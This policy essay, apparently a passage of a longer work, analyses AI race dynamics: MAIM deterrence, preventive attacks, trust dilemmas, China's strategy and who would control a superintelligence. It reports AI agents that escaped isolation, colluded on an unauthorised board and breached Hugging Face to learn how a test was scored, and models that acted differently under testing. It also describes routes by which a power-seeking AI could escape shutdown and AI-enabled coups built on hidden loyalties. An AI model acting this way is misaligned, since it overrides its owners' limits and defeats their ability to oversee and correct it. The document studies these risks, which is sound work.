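Acceptance can be a reasonable response. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that converting AGI into wealth, power and influence could sometimes prove unworkable. A rival that believed this could wait. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence"), uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

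*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If Chinese spies can get into its laboratories, China may keep pace. Better security would lengthen the American lead but also make an attack more likely, because China, unable to keep up by spying, may see no way to stay safe except by force.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to usually respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage, and they want governments to build a system of deterrence around this. They reason that a rival is in danger whether the leader keeps control of its superintelligence or loses it, so the rival will disable the project before it is finished. A leader that foresees this has less reason to begin.

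"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe actions that rivals could take. They could start by spying on developers' messages and devices, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. In the most severe step, a state attacks many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

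Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader couldn't protect itself at a reasonable cost. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers would still threaten it afterwards. They conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, whether or not governments recognise it.

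*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would have to work to keep the standoff between them stable. It recommends that governments tell one another how serious an escalation they consider each action to be, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that they improve their cyber tools to avoid needing missiles, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections could identify data centres that only run consumer services, so that rivals don't attack them. The standoff is meant to last some years, until states can agree on something better.

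Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Nuclear-armed states deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, while under MAIM states would threaten to disable a rival's AI before the rival could use it. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

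### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, object that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They propose a red line at the start of an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no human involvement. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months to years.

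Even with months to respond, a rival would first have to know that the recursion had begun. Anthropic itself relied on a Claude model to rate how far its own research was automated. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when human supervision had stopped mattering. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while an AI that started working without human supervision might go unnoticed outside the company that built it.

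Analysts disagree about how many targets a saboteur would have to hit. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur could succeed by hitting far fewer, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The answer depends on how concentrated the critical work is. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but hitting a few buildings in the Gulf is much easier than stopping a research programme spread across the United States. Developers may also learn to split their largest training runs among many sites.

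A successful attack might also achieve little. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict, which gives a saboteur cover. The same unpredictability makes it hard for the saboteur to tell whether the sabotage worked. A developer that blames a failed run on bad luck also learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

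The threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well carry on. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leading state and the attempt costs 5. If sabotage stops nine projects in ten, the attempt is still worth 10 on average, twice its cost. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time before the attempt cost more than it was worth, unless the saboteur added some other punishment.

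Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but argue that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose slower, less alarming methods. If it refused every demand for inspection, its rivals would at least know what they were dealing with. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a project, but it is less reassuring about what happens next, since the "sober next steps" they mention would presumably include more dangerous attacks.

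Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such fears come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government doesn't need a doctrine to attack a data centre. But a doctrine could make such attacks more frequent by making them seem normal, and any attack could escalate.

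Like Abecassis, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to act at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies' work already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. That makes some interference very likely, but it is much less certain that interference would stop a well-funded project. MAIM is therefore more reliable as a forecast of rivals' behaviour than as a guarantee against dominance.

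### Preventive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop an unfavourable shift in power before it happens. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to one. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

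A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025): the kind of power shift a government expects, how well its preventive options would work, the downsides of using them, and whether it considers conflict with the rival inevitable. A preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Aschenbrenner wants American leaders to hold almost exactly these beliefs.

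The finding about monopolies is plausible even though the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. The state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while its rival is still guessing. It may also have better weapons for an attack and less to fear from retaliation. If so, an attack could come from the leader as well as from a nervous follower. A leader that wants to make its lead permanent has a motive to attack every project behind it, and Bostrom's first route to a permanent nuclear monopoly would have required the same kind of attacks.

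The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to building an atomic bomb. President Kennedy's officials considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet government about cooperating. They never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time, but even that advantage didn't persuade its leaders to launch a preventive attack. But they expected to live with a few Chinese bombs, and might have decided differently if they had thought that China would overtake them within a year.

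Jacob Stokes wrote in 2026 that in some circumstances the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres of a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that both sides want.

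One remedy in the RAND paper that Clark quotes is to run AI development in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would achieve less. This is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to leave data centres vulnerable. Which advice is safer depends on what a rival fears. If AI advances gradually, a rival can tolerate a project it can't destroy, and dispersal removes the temptation to attack. If one project is about to gain a decisive advantage, making it invulnerable removes the rival's last chance to stop it, so the rival may attack while the new data centres are still being built.

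### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence make the race self-defeating. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that states want above all to survive. If so, they argue, a rival would have good reason to attack. The system's owners might also lose control of it, and even if they kept control, it might give a few people overwhelming power at home.

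The paper considers three ways the United States could escape the first danger and finds each unconvincing. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no one to beat. It might hide the project, but the construction sites, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might be so close to winning that it preferred racing to fighting, but then the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

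They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs, using their illustrative numbers arranged to fit the definition of a trust dilemma.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 10 | 0 |
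| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument holds for a state that wants only to survive, since it has no reason to value victory above safe mutual restraint, but not for a government that wants to dominate the world or one that thinks its own system would be easy to control and its rivals too timid to attack.

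It also assumes that restraint would last. If a state expected any agreement to collapse in a few years, and so valued mutual restraint at 3 instead of 10, it would again need more than 50 percent confidence.

One of Katzke and Futerman's examples is a harder case for restraint than their table. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one, and an inspection system that good would be very difficult to create. But the example leaves out the danger of war. If building also carried a 15 percent risk of a ruinous attack, the total risk of building would rise to 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer.

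The assumptions behind a race don't by themselves make racing irrational, but they make it much more dangerous than its supporters usually allow. Whether racing is still worth the danger depends on probabilities that nobody knows, which is also why game theorists reach different answers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

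### How states could show restraint

A state can easily promise not to build superintelligence even if it plans to, so a suspicious rival has little reason to believe the promise. The rival would learn more from measures that a cheating state would be reluctant to accept, such as letting inspectors into its largest data centres or limiting how many chips it puts in one place.

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. This problem is smallest for a technology whose military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and that isn't widely built into other systems. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that no ordinary business requires,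 and a country could keep its military AI on separate computers.

An agreement to limit work on superintelligence would probably be hard to verify in the AI industry of 2026. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, and they use the same models for clients' code and their own research. An inspector could count the chips in a building but might struggle to tell which work was forbidden. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code and report only whether the site was breaking the rules. Both sides would have to trust that AI, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

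Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He knows that promises alone won't create trust. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, centres on protecting society and the AI industry well enough that no sudden attack would be worthwhile. The United States would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and watch rival projects closely. The strategy depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he admits that a single sharp threshold could change everything.

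Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They consider an all-out race a serious risk to American security and want a more resilient AI industry that could deter conflict without holding back American technology. The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a force that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to launch at the first warning. Similarly, a government that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less need to attack early or to stake everything on finishing first.

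In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

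The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing. But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Chinese officials who heard these statements would have had little reason to expect American restraint.

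### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chinese policy emphasizes using AI more than reaching superintelligence first. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which covers fields from manufacturing to public services, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan sets no target date for AGI or superintelligence.

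Mazarr writes that most Western reports on Chinese officials' views agree with this picture. Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying and spreading AI matter as much as having the best model, and they don't see a serious strategic disadvantage approaching. They also think open models could win China long-term influence abroad, even if those models are less powerful. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes the American and Chinese strategies for AI leadership as "dramatically different".

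China's published plans emphasize applications of AI, but there is some evidence that it is also pursuing AGI or superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. These are companies' ambitions, but the Chinese government can direct its companies more easily than the American government can. The emphasis on applications may also be partly due to a shortage of advanced chips, in which case China's strategy could change once it had more. Published plans also wouldn't mention a secret state project.

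On balance, the public evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI and has companies trying to build AGI, but has no known government crash programme for superintelligence. That weakens the American argument for racing out of self-defence. It also makes Chinese non-interference somewhat more plausible for now, because a government that doesn't expect a decisive loss has little reason to risk a war over data centres. Katzke and Futerman say that an unaware rival would leave the United States with no reason to race, but American leaders might still want the advantage for its own sake or fear that China would change its mind later.

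China's attitude could change quickly. If the United States openly began a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have to consider whether American officials knew something they didn't.

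## Who would control the system

Chinese leaders who feared an American superintelligence would probably imagine the American president giving it orders, as do most people who want the United States to build one first. The control assumption is that a state holds the system and that the system does what the state wants. This could fail if the system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it, a company commands it instead of the government, or a small group uses it to take power at home.

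### A system with other goals

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race carries a danger that earlier arms races did not, because people could lose control of what they were racing to build. To give its owner dominance over a nuclear power, a superintelligence would have to break into guarded networks, deceive experienced officials and outplan people who were trying to stop it, and the same skills would help it escape from its owner. Rendall and colleagues liken controlling an unwilling superintelligence to small children controlling an adult. Switching it off might not work, since it could already have copied itself elsewhere or could persuade its operators to leave it running.

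A system might resist its owner because of how developers train it. They reward behaviour that looks like what they want, but capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves well, its developers mostly don't know why, and many goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to interfere, so a system could seek power without being hostile to anyone.

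Rendall and colleagues don't claim that this will happen. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also report that 40 percent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought power-seeking AI had at least a 50 percent chance of emerging by 2043.

One objection is that the owner, unlike a rival state, trains the system, runs it on its own computers and can test thousands of copies before trusting any with something important. A system could therefore defeat China's armed forces but be unable to escape from an American data centre. But this depends on the system behaving in tests much as it would elsewhere, and Rendall and colleagues note that the best current models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. The owner would also weaken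 its controls by using the system for war. A system that attacks foreign networks needs a connection to them, and if it has to act within seconds, nobody can approve each step.

If the system escaped and turned on everyone, it would make little difference which country had built it. The escape could even help a rival. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system might send its code and engineering instructions to a foreign government with little to lose and promise to help it dominate the world.

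Building superintelligence first could still make the world safer if the leader were more careful than its rival. Suppose American officials estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system and a 30 percent chance of China losing control of its own, and only the first system built matters. Finishing first would then reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. If the Americans skipped tests to finish sooner, and this raised their own risk to 25 percent, finishing first would reduce the risk by only 5 points.

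### Whether a longer lead would buy safety

Aschenbrenner treats the problem of control as a reason to get further ahead. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that a country with a long enough lead could pause and use a large share of its computing power for safety research. He thinks a treaty on safety is unlikely to hold, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months.

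The benefit of a longer lead depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of losing control. The table gives illustrative figures for a leader that starts with a 20 percent risk and spends its whole lead on safety.

| Time needed to halve the risk | Risk after 2 months | Risk after 6 months | Risk after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 5% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 years | 19% | 17% | 10% |

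In the first row, Aschenbrenner is right that the difference between a two-month lead and a two-year lead could decide the outcome. In the second, even a two-year lead leaves a risk that few governments would accept from a nuclear power station. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. The best reason for optimism is that AI could do much of the safety research, which would then speed up along with other AI research. But the owner would have to trust the systems doing that work, and knowing whether to trust such systems is part of the problem the research is meant to solve.

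Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable consequences. Another objection is that he assumes the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety while promising "global AI dominance". A government that cared more might still be reluctant to use its lead this way, because it would need the same months and chips to design weapons before its rival caught up.

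A country that leads in safety research has good reason to share it, unlike weapons research, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The incidents of 2026

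Some AI systems have already acted outside the limits their owners set. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, whose cyber abilities it had been testing, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

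METR studied the agents' records for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

The incident is strong evidence that current AI agents can cooperate on a large scale to do something their owner never asked for. It also shows that an owner can be slow to notice, since OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. The agents were trying to find out how a test is scored, which is much closer to cheating on an exam than to rebellion, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted power. OpenAI was still able to contain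 them and pause some of its training.

The incident can't show how a superintelligence would behave. A more capable system might understand its owner's wishes better and respect them. It might instead break the rules without leaving records for METR to read, whereas the incidents of 2026 were detected.

Anthropic was also affected. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A developer that doubts it can control its most capable system may therefore be unable to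 use it, and the same could be true of a government with a superintelligence.

### A company in command

Even if a system were perfectly obedient, the question of who controlled it would remain, and in the United States that would probably be a company at first. Truman did not need a company's permission to use an atomic bomb, but a later president might find that the most powerful system in the country belonged to people with their own customers, shareholders and views about war.

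In June 2026 the government showed how quickly it could restrict such a company. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it three days later to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

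Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same software flaws, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

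The government could therefore act within hours to stop a company from supplying a model. Forcing the company to allow a particular use of the model is harder. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". That designation could cost Anthropic business, but it did not give the Pentagon the uses it wanted. A state that hopes to dominate others needs to direct the system as well as keep it from foreigners.

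The government has since gained more access to the models companies are building. An executive order of 2 June asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised government testers early access, help from its technical staff and computing power for their research. These arrangements let officials find dangers before the public gets a model. If the government had no other access, though, it would first see a new model only a month before foreign customers could buy it.

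The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also leaves the companies in charge. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Good auditors might make a company less likely to lose control of its system. But none of these measures gives the president authority over what the system does, and a company that expected to win the race could withdraw.

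If a company controlled the system, the country might still gain taxes, jobs and better weapons, but on terms the company had agreed to. The government could restrict the company's foreign sales to keep more of the benefits at home, but that would risk driving customers to foreign competitors. After June 2026, every foreign business that relied on an American model had reason to look for one that Washington could not switch off, and some of the alternatives are Chinese.

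The government's power over AI companies depends partly on what they need from it. Bove notes that Anthropic relies on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, both of which gave it reasons to cooperate. A company with a superintelligence might need contracts and investors much less, but its data centres would still be on American soil, where the government could seize them. Of the three failures, this is probably the easiest for a determined government to correct, provided it acts before the company becomes too powerful and the staff agree to stay. Situational Awareness says that American AI laboratories have a duty to work with the military and intelligence agencies.

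### A seizure of power at home

Government command would settle the dispute with the company, but it would also give a few officials control of the system. Aschenbrenner worries about this in China, where he writes that a dictator could have robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient" and would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular rebellion. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators in the United States too.

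*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse. In December 2024, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers from the building, the lawmakers voted against martial law within three hours, and Yoon agreed to lift it before morning.

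Advanced AI could let one person or a small group take power without relying on many other people. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The people who build AI systems could secretly make the systems loyal to their builders, and those systems might build the same loyalty into successors they helped design. A small group could also keep the best system to itself and use its abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

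Nobody has carried out a coup by replacing soldiers with loyal machines, and armies still consist mostly of people, so this is probably some way off. Exclusive access to the system is a more immediate danger because it requires no robots. A secret national project would create such access, since only a few people would know what the system could do or be able to use it.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have auditors check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the best systems among several institutions. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These protections are sensible, but they make a national lead harder to keep, because every additional auditor, supplier and institution gives foreign spies another way in. A government that brought all the work into one secure laboratory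 might stay ahead of China for longer, but it would make it easier for a few people there to take over.

Solving the problem of control can also make a coup easier. A system that did exactly what its operator wanted would be less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it would also help an operator who wanted to overthrow the constitution. A system that refused unlawful orders would be safer for citizens. It might also refuse to attack another country without warning, so a government set on dominance would have a reason to remove that safeguard.

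A coup planned by humans could leave the AI in power. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. A system with its own goals would then have a much better opportunity to take power than it would under an ordinary government. The commenter also accepted that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, this would be evidence of obedience.

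If a few people took over the leading country, they would control its lead. Most citizens could end up worse off than if their country had tied with its rival, because they would have lost their say over a government that no longer needed their work, taxes or military service. When deciding whether to race, a leader who expected to command the system personally could value winning far more than voters should.

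Rivals would also have more to fear, since a ruler with a loyal machine army would not have to answer to war-weary voters as Truman did. This weakens Aschenbrenner's plan for a peaceful end to the race, in which the United States, once it was clearly going to win, would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted rules on safety and proliferation. The Chinese government would have to rely on a promise from whoever commanded the system, who might not be the person who made the offer.
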